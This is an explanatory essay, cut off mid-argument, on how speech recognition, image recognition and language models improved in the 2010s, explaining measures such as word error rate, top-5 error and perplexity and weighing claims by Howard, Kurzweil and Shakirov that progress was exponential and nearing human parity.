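# Is progress in machine perception and language generation exponential, and does it reach human parity?

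## What is measured, and what "exponential" and "human parity" mean

Machine perception is the part of artificial intelligence that turns sound and images into words, such as a transcript of a phone call or the name of the animal in a photograph. Language generation is the writing of text by computer, from one-line captions to essays. In the mid-2010s, error rates on the standard tests of speech and image recognition fell fast, and neural networks began to write sentences. Some observers concluded that progress was exponential and that machines would soon match people. Both conclusions depend on the choice of measure, because "exponential" describes how a number changes over time and "match people" compares a machine's number with a person's.

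Deep learning set off the change. A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit weights the numbers it receives from the layer before, adds them up and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the right answers. A deep network has many layers, and training also determines which patterns in the raw pixels or sound matter, which engineers used to decide largely by hand. The idea was decades old, but it needed large collections of labelled examples and fast processors. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), an account of a yearly image recognition contest by its organisers, places the turning point in 2012. The winners of the two earlier contests had fed hand-designed image features into simpler statistical classifiers. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto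 won clearly with a deep network of 60 million weights that worked directly on the pixels' colour values, and a year later most entrants used networks of that kind. The same method also worked on speech and text, and it improved with more data and computing power, so nobody could predict its limits.

### Word error rate, top-5 error and perplexity

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems. The items have to be new to the system. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), warns that a model looks better than it is if test sentences slip into its training data. It adds that even an honest team can tune its system to a test set by running the test too often.

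Word error rate (WER) measures errors in speech recognition. A person first writes a reference transcript of the recording. A program then lines up the system's transcript with the reference in the way that needs the fewest corrections, and counts the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). The WER is (S + D + I) / N, where N is the number of words in the reference.

WER = (S + D + I) / N

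Suppose a speaker says "the ship leaves the harbour at nine" and the system writes "the sheep leaves harbour at about nine". "Sheep" for "ship" is a substitution, the missing second "the" is a deletion, and "about" is an insertion. Three errors in seven spoken words give a WER of 43%.

WER gives every error the same weight, even though in the example "sheep" spoils the sentence and the missing "the" does no harm. Because insertions count as errors, a system that writes many words nobody spoke can score above 100%. The score also depends on rules such as whether "um" counts as a word and whether "I'm" matches "I am", so two laboratories can compare results only if they apply the same rules. Even so, *A text-to-text Alignment Algorithm* (2025) reports that WER was still the de facto standard in 2025, and proposes a more exact way of lining up transcripts to study individual errors.

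For images, the usual measure of the period was top-5 error. The ImageNet contest had 1,000 categories, and each photograph had only one label, because labelling every object in more than a million pictures would have cost too much. If a picture shows a strawberry and an apple but is labelled "strawberry", a system that answers "apple" is marked wrong even though the picture contains an apple. Russakovsky and colleagues therefore let each system name five categories per picture and counted an error only if none of them matched the label.

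top-5 error = images whose correct label is not among the five guesses / all images

Top-1 error is stricter because it counts only the system's first choice. Five different random guesses among 1,000 categories would include the image's label once in 200 images on average, so random guessing has a top-5 error of 99.5%.

Written language has no single right answer to check against, so researchers can instead measure how well a language model predicts text that a person has already written. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word (in practice often a piece of a word), and it can write by drawing words according to those probabilities. Perplexity sums up the model's uncertainty over a test text of N words, in which the model assigned probability p₁ to the actual first word, p₂ to the actual second word, and so on.

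perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N))^(1/N)

If a model gives the four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words at each step. If the third probability were 1/2,048 instead of 1/8, the perplexity would be 16, so a single badly predicted word would quadruple it. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, but no model can reach that on ordinary prose, because the preceding words do not fully determine the next one.

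Perplexity is an old measure that is still in use, and developers often quote its logarithm, called cross-entropy loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed it as a common yardstick for AI developers. Replying from the rival company Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) noted that it describes only the raw model, before a second stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Perplexity also does not directly measure whether the text a model writes is true or worth reading, and two models' perplexities are comparable only if both models divide text into the same units.

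### Linear, exponential and S-shaped change

Exponential progress means change by a constant factor per unit of time. For an error rate, the factor is easiest to state as the halving time, which is how long the error takes to fall by half. The table shows three invented systems, each starting with an error of 32%.

| Year | Linear: error falls 5 points a year | Exponential: error halves every year | Accuracy in the exponential case | S-shaped: error levels off at about 4% |
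|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 32% | 68% | 32% |
| 1 | 27% | 16% | 84% | 31% |
| 2 | 22% | 8% | 92% | 27% |
| 3 | 17% | 4% | 96% | 18% |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | 98% | 9% |
| 5 | 7% | 1% | 99% | 5% |
| 6 | 2% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 4% |

The linear series has to break off, because in year 7 the error would be less than nothing. The exponential series could in principle run for ever and never touch zero. If E₀ is the error at the start and h the halving time, the error after t years is

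E(t) = E₀ × 2^(−t/h)

and taking logarithms to base 2 turns this into

log₂ E(t) = log₂ E₀ − t/h

which is the equation of a straight line. For the series in the table the logarithms are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1. A chart with a logarithmic scale does this work for the eye: it gives the step from 32% to 16% the same height as the step from 2% to 1%. An exponentially falling error appears on it as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter halving time. Analysts use the same device for other quantities. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of the length of task that AI systems can complete, so that steady growth by a constant factor shows up as a line.

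The same system's accuracy rises by 16 points in the first year and by half a point in the sixth. Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so its curve must flatten near the top, however regularly the error halves. A plot of accuracy therefore shows progress slowing, while a plot of the logarithm of the error shows a steady pace. The second plot is usually fairer. A typist correcting a transcript of 10,000 words has 100 mistakes to fix at 99% accuracy and only 50 at 99.5%. But "exponential" here does not mean explosive growth, as it does in everyday use, because an error that falls exponentially brings a smaller gain in accuracy points every year.

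The last column is an S-curve, which changes slowly, then quickly, then levels off. An observer who knew only years 3 to 5, with errors of 18%, 9% and 5%, would reasonably conclude that the error was halving every year and forecast about 2.5% for year 6, but the error that year is 4% and stays there.

One cause of such a levelling off is an error floor, the error that remains because the reference answers themselves are wrong or ambiguous. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. About 6.5% of its questions contain mistakes, so no system can legitimately score much above 93%. The newsletter describes how scores on such tests stay near the minimum while the items are too hard, then climb, then bunch together under the ceiling, at which point the benchmark is saturated. An S-curve can therefore reflect the range of difficulty in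 the test as much as the progress of the systems, because a steadily improving system will produce one on any test whose items are all about equally hard.

Reducing error rates over time depends on people adding data and computing power. The relation between these inputs and the error often resembles a power law, in which multiplying the input by a constant factor multiplies the error by a constant factor. If ten times the computing power halves the error, and developers use ten times as much every two years, the error halves every two years, which is an exponential decline over time. If the tenfold increase starts to take four years, the halving time doubles, even though the relation between computing power and error has not changed. Extrapolating the trend is therefore partly a forecast of how much developers will spend.

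### Parity with whom, on what, and in which errors

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people got on the same test as the machine, under stated conditions. From here on, human parity means a machine score equal to or better than that baseline. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), by a team at Microsoft, defines it a little differently. The team started from the idea that a bilingual judge finds a machine's translation as good as a person's, and turned it into a statistical rule. Judges score the human and machine translations of a whole test set, and the machine has reached parity if the two sets of scores show no statistically significant difference. The team used judges because a sentence can have many good translations, and a program that counts matches with one reference will mark down a perfect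 translation that uses other words. Parity in this sense does not mean that the machine is better than people or free of mistakes.

A rule of this kind is easier to satisfy with a small test. *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) points out that finding no significant difference may mean that none exists, or only that the sample was too small to reveal it. Suppose that translators leave something out in 2 of 200 sentences and the machine does so in 6 of 200. That difference is not statistically significant, so the machine counts as equal. With 20 and 60 omissions in 2,000 sentences each, the rates are the same but the difference is significant, and the machine no longer counts as equal.

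Whether a machine reaches human parity also depends on which people set the baseline. An average person, a working professional and the best expert can perform very differently, and the gap varies with the task. Nearly everyone can tell a dog from a ship, but few can name a hundred breeds of dog. On a test with many breeds, a machine may beat the average person and lose to a dog-show judge, and the result will reflect what each has memorised more than how well each can see. In transcription, a professional who replays a passage and looks up the names will do better than someone who types what they hear once. Hassan and colleagues treated professional translators separately from crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. They had noticed that crowd workers often started from the output of a translation program, which means that a human baseline can include machine translation.

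A score is also specific to its test. Jurafsky and Martin advise testing a speech recogniser on chemistry lectures if it will be used on chemistry lectures. This guards against distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it is used on. A recogniser trained on people reading aloud in quiet rooms may do badly with a family talking over one another in a car. People also make more errors in the car, so parity there requires that the machine's errors rise no faster than theirs. Hassan and colleagues say that parity on one test set does not necessarily carry over to other subjects or language pairs. An experiment can establish parity on one test but not in all conditions, though one bad result is enough to refute that broader claim.

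A person and a machine with equal scores may also make different kinds of mistakes. Each can mislabel 5% of a set of photographs, the person by confusing two terriers and the machine by calling a terrier a container ship. The ImageNet organisers at first also computed an error that gave a larger penalty the further apart the two categories lay in a tree of concepts. Russakovsky and colleagues found that it ranked the competing systems in the same order as top-5 error, and from 2012 they used top-5 error alone. The matching rankings were a good reason to drop the measure from a contest between machines, but they are a weaker reason to leave it out of a comparison with people, whose mistakes may be of another sort. To compare the kinds of mistakes made in translation, *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* counts wrong terms, omissions and typographical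 slips separately. An editor who looks for mistakes where human translators tend to make them may miss one that no human translator would make.

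## What machines could recognise and write around 2015

Speech recognition was already a mature branch of engineering before deep learning. A typical recogniser of 2009 was a chain of separately built parts. The first part cut the recording into overlapping slices of a few hundredths of a second and measured how much energy each slice had at different pitches. An acoustic model then estimated which speech sound, such as the "k" in "cat", each slice belonged to. A pronunciation dictionary linked sounds to words, and a language model gave higher scores to word sequences common in written text. A hidden Markov model, a statistical description of how one sound follows another, combined these parts.

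The acoustic model was usually a Gaussian mixture, which describes the typical measurements for each sound as a sum of bell curves. Researchers had tried replacing it with neural networks in the early 1990s, and from about 2009 they tried again with much deeper ones, without changing the rest of the system. *Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014) lists one group's results on a test set of recorded telephone conversations. The group's Gaussian-mixture system had a word error rate of 25.8%, and its hybrid with a neural network had 18.4%, a reduction of more than a quarter.

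### One network from sound to letters

Hannun and colleagues built Deep Speech at the Silicon Valley laboratory of Baidu, a Chinese internet company. It replaced most of the speech-recognition chain with a single network that took in measurements of pitch and energy and put out letters, so the engineers needed neither a pronunciation dictionary nor a list of speech sounds. One of the network's five hidden layers was recurrent. It passed its result for each moment on to the next, so earlier sounds affected how the network treated later ones. The layer did this both forwards and backwards through the recording.

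For every slice of sound, the network gave a probability to each letter, the space, the apostrophe and a "blank". The blank helps the network learn from transcripts, which list the letters of a recording but not when each one occurs. In a method called connectionist temporal classification, a program merges repeated letters and then deletes the blanks, so that "cc–aa–t" and "c–a–tt" both become "cat". Training raises the combined probability of all the sequences that reduce to the right transcript, so nobody has to mark where each letter begins.

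The raw output was often correct, and where it was wrong it tended to be a plausible misspelling. The network turned "are there any tickets for the game" into "arther n tickets for the game". Hannun and colleagues therefore kept one part of the old chain, the language model, and searched for the transcript c with the highest combined score:

score(c) = log P(c given the sound) + α × log P(c as text) + β × number of words in c

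The first term comes from the network and the second from a language model trained on 220 million written phrases. The team chose α and β by testing values on separate recordings. The second term favours "are there any" over "arther n", which hardly ever occurs in writing.

Replacing the chain with a single network did not by itself lower the error. With the 300 hours of telephone speech that most groups used for training, Deep Speech had a word error rate of 25.9% on the telephone test, no better than the old Gaussian mixture. An average of four such networks trained on 2,300 hours of speech reached 16.0%, the lowest published for the full test set, while a conventional hybrid trained on 2,000 hours had 19.9%. The single network did better when training data was plentiful, though averaging four of them accounts for part of the lead. On the easier half of the calls, the Switchboard recordings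 on which Microsoft would claim human parity in 2016, another group's hybrid was still ahead with 10.4%.

The team also trained the system to handle noise. They mixed clean recordings with sounds from thousands of video clips, and played loud noise through the headphones of people being recorded, because people change their voices when they talk over noise. In a trial on 100 noisy recordings, adding noise to the training data cut the error rate from 28.7% to 22.6%. The full system made 19.1% errors on Baidu's own noisy test, against 30.5% for Google's, the best of four commercial products. The exact margin is unreliable because the test included only 82 noisy recordings, those that all five systems had answered. The clearer result is that noise roughly tripled every system's error rate, or raised it even more.

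### Deep Speech 2 and the paid transcribers

The first Deep Speech paper had no human baseline. A year later, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2015) included one for a larger system from the same laboratory. Its best English network had 11 layers, seven of them recurrent, and learned from 11,940 hours of speech. When the team trained one design on different amounts of data, the error rate on ordinary recordings was 29.2% with 120 hours, 13.8% with 1,200 and 8.5% with 12,000. Amodei and colleagues describe this as a power law in which ten times the data removes about 40% of the errors. The second tenfold increase fits that description, cutting errors by 39%, but the first cut them by 53%, so the proportional gain shrank over this range.

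The human baseline came from crowd workers, mostly in the United States, who were paid through Amazon Mechanical Turk to transcribe the test recordings. Two workers transcribed each clip of about five seconds, taking 27 seconds on average and replaying it as often as they liked. The human score used only the better of the two transcripts, chosen by comparing both with the reference transcript, which favours the humans. But the workers were not professional transcribers, and a five-second clip gives little context for an unfamiliar name.

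| Test recordings | Deep Speech (2014) | Deep Speech 2 (2015) | Paid transcribers | Machine errors per human error, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* read aloud, 1992 set | 4.94% | 3.60% | 5.03% | 0.72 |
| *Wall Street Journal* read aloud, 1993 set | 6.94% | 4.98% | 8.08% | 0.62 |
| Audiobooks, clearer (LibriSpeech "clean") | 7.89% | 5.33% | 5.83% | 0.91 |
| Audiobooks, harder (LibriSpeech "other") | 21.74% | 13.25% | 12.69% | 1.04 |
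| American and Canadian accents | 15.01% | 7.55% | 4.85% | 1.56 |
| British, Irish, South African, Australian and New Zealand accents | 28.46% | 13.56% | 8.15% | 1.66 |
| Continental European accents | 31.20% | 17.55% | 12.76% | 1.38 |
| Indian accents | 45.35% | 22.44% | 22.15% | 1.01 |
| Newspaper sentences without noise (CHiME) | 6.30% | 3.34% | 3.46% | 0.97 |
| The same in real noise | 67.94% | 21.79% | 11.84% | 1.84 |
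| The same with noise added by computer | 80.27% | 45.05% | 31.33% | 1.44 |

The system reached human parity, as defined here, on four of the eleven test sets. All four consisted of newspaper articles or books read aloud in quiet conditions. The training data included 80 hours of *Wall Street Journal* readings and 960 hours of audiobooks, so the system was tested on the kind of material it had learned from. When the same newspaper sentences were recorded on a bus, in a café or on a street, the system made almost twice as many errors as the transcribers.

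The machine and the human transcribers nearly tied on Indian accents, largely because the transcribers did poorly. Both had error rates of 22%, which was worse than the machine's rate on the other accents and the transcribers' 5% on American and Canadian speakers. Most of the transcribers lived in the United States. Transcribers from Delhi would very probably have done better and clearly beaten the machine.

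Shakirov's *Review of state-of-the-arts in artificial intelligence* (2016) tabulates some of these numbers for four of the eleven sets: real noise, European accents, the 1993 newspaper readings and the harder audiobooks. His figures agree with the original tables. Those in his 2014 row come from Amodei and colleagues, who ran the older system on the new sets; the 2014 paper used other recordings. His choice of sets affects the impression the table gives. It includes the set with exceptionally fast progress, real noise, where the error fell by a factor of three between the two systems, compared with 1.4 to 2.1 on the other ten sets. It also leaves out three of the four sets on which the machine had already overtaken the transcribers.

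Amodei and colleagues trained almost the same design on 9,400 hours of Mandarin, with Chinese characters in place of letters. On 100 short voice queries, the system got 3.7% of the characters wrong, and a group of five people working together got 4.0% wrong. With so few queries, that difference may be only a handful of characters. On another 250 queries, the system's error rate was 5.7% and a single person's was 9.7%. The system's backward pass could not start until the speaker had finished, so the team built a forward-only version for live use. Its error rate on a Mandarin development set was 6.1% instead of 5.8%.

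### Images: deeper networks, fewer errors

The record in image recognition is easier to follow because one yearly contest, ImageNet, kept the same format. The table gives the winners of its classification task. The figures up to 2014 come from Russakovsky and colleagues and cover only entries that used the organisers' training pictures.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Main ingredient |
|---|---|---|---|
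| 2010 | NEC and partner universities | 28.2% | Hand-designed features and a simple classifier |
| 2011 | Xerox Research Centre Europe | 25.8% | More detailed hand-designed features, compressed |
| 2012 | University of Toronto (AlexNet) | 16.4% | A deep convolutional network |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Several improved networks, averaged |
| 2014 | Google (GoogLeNet) | 6.7% | A deeper and wider network at a modest computing cost |
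| 2015 | Microsoft (ResNet) | 3.6% | Up to 152 layers with shortcuts |

The organisers changed some of the categories before the 2011 and 2012 contests, so the early rows are not strictly comparable. Shakirov's version of the table has 15.3% for 2012 and 11.2% for 2013, which the same two teams achieved with entries that used extra training pictures.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the Toronto network, which researchers later named AlexNet after Alex Krizhevsky. It had five convolutional layers, followed by layers that combined information from the whole picture. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the picture and computes a result at each position. Because the weights are the same everywhere, a grid that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to it in every other corner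 too, and the network needs far fewer weights than if it had to learn each position separately. Later layers apply the same operation to the results of earlier ones and so respond to larger patterns, such as a wheel or an ear. The team trained AlexNet on graphics processors and used dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any one of them. On the 2010 contest's pictures, AlexNet had a top-5 error of 18.9%, compared with 28.2% for that year's winner, so the changed categories do not explain the leap of 2012.

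In 2013, Clarifai won by visualising what the inner layers responded to and using this to help choose its designs. GoogLeNet processed each part of the picture at several scales in parallel, and extra layers compressed the intermediate results so that the network could grow without a matching rise in computation. The runner-up in 2014, from the University of Oxford, had a top-5 error of 7.3% with a plainer design of up to 19 layers, so depth seemed to matter most.

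But engineers could not keep improving networks just by adding layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared two plain networks trained on ImageNet. The 34-layer network had a top-1 error of 28.5%, slightly worse than the 18-layer network's 27.9%. It also did worse on the training images, so memorising them does not explain the gap. This is odd, because a 34-layer network could match the 18-layer one by copying its layers and having the other 16 pass their input on unchanged. The training procedure did not find that solution or a better one.

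He and colleagues, at Microsoft Research, changed what the layers have to learn. In a residual network, a shortcut carries the input x of a small block of layers around the block and adds it to the block's output F(x):

y = F(x) + x

The layers now learn only the difference between input and output. If a block works best by leaving its input unchanged, training only has to push its weights towards zero, which is much easier than learning to reproduce the input exactly through several layers. The shortcuts add no weights. With them, the 34-layer network's top-1 error fell to 25.0%, compared with 27.9% for an 18-layer network with shortcuts. A 152-layer version needed less computation than the previous year's Oxford network. The winning entry in 2015 averaged six residual networks and had a top-5 error of 3.57%, below the 5.1% that Andrej Karpathy, a Stanford doctoral student, had scored when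 he took the test.

Accuracy varied widely between categories. For each category, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result of any entry from 2012 to 2014. By this generous count, machines named every test picture correctly in 121 of the 1,000 categories, including the red fox and the stingray. Accuracy fell as low as 59% in the hardest categories, which included hooks, water bottles, velvet and restaurants. Finding objects was also much harder than naming them. In a separate task in the 2014 contest, systems had to draw a box around every object from 200 categories. The best entry scored 43.9 out of 100 on a measure that rises with objects found and falls with false alarms.

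### Language models: predicting the next word

For decades the standard language model was the n-gram model, which counts how often a word has followed the few words before it. A 5-gram model uses only the previous four words. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* (Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues, 2013) introduced a large shared test with almost a billion words of training text, and reported a perplexity of 67.6 for a good 5-gram model. Combining several techniques reduced perplexity by 35%, which is a 10% reduction in bits, the logarithmic form of perplexity. Both percentages are equally correct descriptions of the improvement.

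A recurrent network has no fixed limit on how far back it can look. It takes in one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, its state, that carries forward information about everything so far. In a simple recurrent network, training has trouble connecting a word with another one many steps earlier, because the signal that adjusts the weights fades on the way back. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds memory cells with gates. Each cell follows a rule of this form at every word:

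new memory = f × old memory + i × new content

The network computes the gates f and i, both between 0 and 1, from the current word and its own previous state. When f is near 1 and i is near 0, the cell keeps its content. For instance, it can store that the subject of a sentence is plural until it reaches the verb that must agree with it.

Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, scaled LSTMs as far as Google's hardware allowed. Most of the improvement came from size. Perplexity fell from 54.1 for a network with 512 memory cells to 43.7 with 2,048 cells and 30.6 with two layers of 8,192 cells. A version that built its representation of each word from the spelling reached 30.0, compared with 51.3 for the best previous single model, and took three weeks to train on 32 graphics processors. Averaging ten LSTMs with a model based on word counts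 lowered perplexity to 23.7 (Shakirov gives 24.2), compared with the previous record of 41.0 for combined models. The LSTM's advantage over the 5-gram model was largest for rare words.

Chelba and colleagues shuffled the sentences when they built this benchmark, so the previous sentence did not help predict the next one. A model could therefore set a record on it without any ability to continue a story or an argument.

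Jozefowicz and colleagues published some sentences that their models had generated, after discarding short and offensive ones. One of them, "Check back for updates on this breaking news story", could have come from a journalist. Another describes about 800 people gathering "at Hever Castle on Long Beach", although the castle is in Kent, and compares the size of the crowd with that of a funeral cortège. In a third, companies face "ever-changing and ever-changing environmental challenges". The grammar is nearly always right and the tone is that of a news agency, but a reader notices errors in the content within a line or two.

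In a widely read blog post of May 2015 on recurrent networks, Karpathy showed the same strengths and weaknesses with a simpler method. His LSTMs predicted one character at a time, so they had to learn spelling as well as grammar. A network trained on Shakespeare wrote scenes with speakers' names, line breaks and archaic vocabulary, but no plot. One trained on Linux source code wrote neatly indented functions with comments, but used variables it had never defined. Samples from different stages of training on *War and Peace* showed that the network learned to separate words with spaces first, then to spell short common words, and later longer words and names. The method made a striking demonstration but did not give the best predictions. When Jozefowicz and colleagues let the last stage of their model spell words out letter by letter, its perplexity worsened from 30.0 to 47.9.

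### A chatbot made of film subtitles

A language model can also hold a conversation if it treats the reply as a continuation of what the other person has just typed. Vinyals and Le (2015) built such a chatbot at Google and described it in *A Neural Conversational Model*. It had no hand-written rules, unlike earlier chatbots, which had mostly relied on them. An LSTM reads the user's sentence word by word, and its final state serves as a summary. From that state it produces a reply, choosing a probable word and feeding it back in to choose the next. Similar networks were by then translating sentences and captioning photographs.

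Vinyals and Le trained one version on chats from a computer helpdesk and another on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. Their perplexities were 8 on the helpdesk chats and 17 on the subtitles, compared with 18 and 28 for n-gram models. These lower figures do not mean the models are better than the one with a perplexity of 30 on news text, because helpdesk staff repeat themselves, which makes their next word easier to guess.

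The helpdesk version was sometimes useful. When a user could not reach the company network, it asked about the operating system, the error message and whether the user was at home, then pointed to a web page that solved the problem. In another chat it answered "ok great" to someone who had forgotten a password, and it asked a user who had already mentioned using Linux whether the machine ran Windows XP or Windows 7.

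The version trained on subtitles answered that a cat has four legs, a spider three and a centipede eight. It correctly added two and two, but gave "seventy-two" for ten minus two. It answered that the purpose of life is "to serve the greater good" and gave "the fact that you have a child" as an example of something immoral. When Vinyals and Le asked about its job in two different ways, it answered first that it was a lawyer and then that it was a doctor. They expected this inconsistency, because the training only rewards a likely next sentence, and in subtitles many characters with different jobs answer such questions. The subtitle files also do not mark who is speaking, so the model learned to treat every line as a reply to the previous one, even when the same character was still talking.

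Four judges compared the chatbot's answers to 200 questions with those of CleverBot, a popular older chatbot. At least three of them preferred the new chatbot's answer on 97 questions and CleverBot's on 60. They called 20 a tie and disagreed on the rest. The comparison included no human answers. The judges also assessed each question separately, so they didn't penalise a chatbot for changing its profession between questions.

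### News stories from templates

Newspapers were already printing factually correct articles written by software that used no neural networks. In 2014 the Associated Press began publishing automated stories on company earnings, using software from Automated Insights. Narrative Science, a competitor, sold software that turned baseball statistics into match reports. Such programs start from a table of figures. A journalist or engineer writes sentences with gaps, such as "[Company] reported a quarterly profit of [amount], [up/down] [percentage] from a year earlier", and rules for choosing among them. One rule might insert "beating analysts' expectations" if the profit is higher than the average forecast. In a match report, another might find the moment when the lead changed hands and put it first.

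A template-based story is accurate as long as its figures and rules are right, and it stays on its subject because a person has planned the order. But a person also has to write every kind of sentence in advance. If a chief executive resigns in the middle of the quarter and the table has no column for it, the story will omit the resignation. The LSTMs could produce a sentence on any topic in their training text, including sentences nobody had foreseen, but they had no table to keep them to the facts and no plan for the next paragraph. An editor in 2015 who needed 1,000 usable articles by evening would have chosen the templates, whose fluency came entirely from the people who wrote them.

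### Why prose lagged behind perception

The gap between machine and human performance therefore varied greatly between tasks in early 2016. Machines matched or beat the available human baselines on clean read speech and on ImageNet, but in real noise they made nearly twice as many transcription errors as people. No benchmark of the period compared pages of connected prose written by machines with human ones, and the machine samples were so clearly worse that a formal test seemed unnecessary.

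Part of the explanation is how much the input constrains the output. An image classifier makes one decision, based on the whole picture. A speech recogniser makes many, but the recording constrains each word, and the next clear syllable lets it recover from a mistake. A program that writes freely relies mainly on its own earlier words. If it writes that Hever Castle is in California, nothing in the input contradicts the error, and every later sentence has to either fit with it or expose it. Longer texts offer more chances for such errors, but the benchmarks of the time scored shuffled sentences and single replies.

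## The claims of 2014 to 2017 that machines would soon match people

In his talk *The wonderful and terrifying implications of computers that can learn*, Jeremy Howard (2014) said that computers could now see, hear, read and write, all through deep learning. He thought that even their writing was close to human level. Howard was a former president of Kaggle, which runs machine learning competitions, and had founded a company that applied deep learning to medical diagnosis. He gave the talk in Brussels in December 2014, and it has had 2.7 million views on the TED website.

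As an example of machine hearing, Howard played a recording of Richard Rashid, a Microsoft researcher, demonstrating a system that transcribed his English, translated it into Chinese and spoke the result in an imitation of his voice. In the transcript on HOPE English, Rashid admits to "quite a few errors". For vision, Howard cited a 2011 traffic-sign benchmark on which a network was about twice as good as people, and ImageNet, where the error had fallen to 6%. He said the ImageNet result was also better than people, but this was premature, as machines did not beat Karpathy's score until 2015. For reading, he mentioned a Stanford program that could tell whether a sentence was negative in tone and a Swiss program that recognised written Chinese about as well as native speakers.

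Howard's evidence for machine writing was a program that described photographs in sentences such as "a man in a black shirt playing a guitar". People preferred its caption to a human one in a quarter of comparisons; parity would be half. The program was two weeks old, and Howard expected such systems to be "well past human performance" within about a year, by the end of 2015. A single score cannot show a rate of improvement, so he was presumably assuming that captions would improve as fast as image recognition, where the error rate had more than halved in two years.

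Howard then made a more general claim. He said that human performance grows gradually but deep learning "grows in capability exponentially", and that in five years, by the end of 2019, computers would be "off this chart". He did not name a unit of capability, so nobody can check whether it grew by a constant factor. His first reason was that deep learning has no theoretical limits and improves with more data and computing time. His second was that better computers help people build still better ones, so this revolution would never level off as the Industrial Revolution had. Experiments support the first reason, but it does not establish how fast deep learning will improve. If errors fall as a power law in the amount of data, as Baidu's speech experiments suggested, steady exponential progress needs exponentially growing amounts of data.

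Services make up more than 80% of employment in much of the developed world, and Howard also said they consist of exactly the things computers had just learned to do. His own demonstration supports the weaker claim that a person guiding a computer can do some of this work much faster. He sorted 1.5 million car photographs by camera angle in about 15 minutes, a job he said used to take five or six people about seven years. He guided the program throughout and corrected it when it confused the fronts of cars with the backs, and he described this as people and computers working together.

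### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The claim that progress is exponential is older than the success of deep learning. Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that technology, like biological evolution, uses the results of each stage to create the next, so progress speeds up exponentially. He wrote that people miss this because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line, and they project the current pace forward. He estimated that the pace doubles every decade and that the 21st century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate.

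He supported the law with a small mathematical model. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V the computing power that a dollar buys. Kurzweil assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to the computing power available:

V = a × W

dW/dt = b × V = ab × W

W(t) = W₀ × e^(abt)

In this model, knowledge grows like capital earning compound interest. Kurzweil then added that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate rise. His data on 49 calculators and computers of the 20th century fit that pattern, with speed per dollar doubling every three years up to 1950, every two years up to 1966 and every year by about 2000. But the model assumes b stays constant. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, b shrinks and growth slows.

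He used this trend to predict dates. He estimated the brain's capacity at 100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second, or 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He called this hardware "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence. He expected the software to come partly from scanning the brain and copying its design, and thought computers would read and understand text on their own by the second decade of the century.

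Kurzweil claimed less about any single method than Howard did. He argued that each method follows an S-curve, and that growth continues only because another method replaces it. He expected even Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. Under his law, deep learning would eventually plateau and another method would replace it. His law also concerns the price of computation, which can fall steadily without a steady fall in transcription errors.

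### Shakirov's extrapolation from the benchmarks

Vladimir Shakirov, of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology, made a more detailed argument in a May 2016 review. He extrapolated from published scores and concluded that human-level AI was reasonably probable within 5 to 10 years (between 2021 and 2026). He conceded that the future of science is hard to predict and that the better arguments might outweigh the others only by 60 to 40.

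He began with language. He reasoned that a network that writes something inconsistent has given too much probability to unsuitable words, so its perplexity could still be lower. A network with low enough perplexity should therefore write coherent stories and show common sense. For one type of LSTM, the best perplexities he had were 38 with 256 hidden units and 27 with 1,024. From these he predicted less than 20 with 4,096 units, less than 15 with 8,192, and well below 10 for several large networks combined and trained on more text. He thought chatbots that "write reasonable stories" were quite probable in 2016.

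The extrapolation rests on two measurements. If every fourfold increase in units cuts perplexity by the same factor, 4,096 units give 19 and 8,192 give 16, so the first prediction follows and the second is a little optimistic. The larger difficulty is deciding what perplexity is "low enough". Suppose one word in a hundred decides whether a story is consistent, and a better model raises the probability of the right word there from 1/1,000 to 1/10. The story would be much better for the reader, but perplexity would fall only from 30 to 28.6. A model can also lower its perplexity by many points by predicting ordinary words better, and still contradict itself as often as before.

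Shakirov looked for a human value to aim at. In 1951 the mathematician Claude Shannon had estimated, from people's guesses at the next letter of a text, that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits of information per character. Shakirov converted the lower bound, more exactly 0.648 bits, at 5.5 characters per word including the space:

2^(0.648 × 5.5) ≈ 11.8

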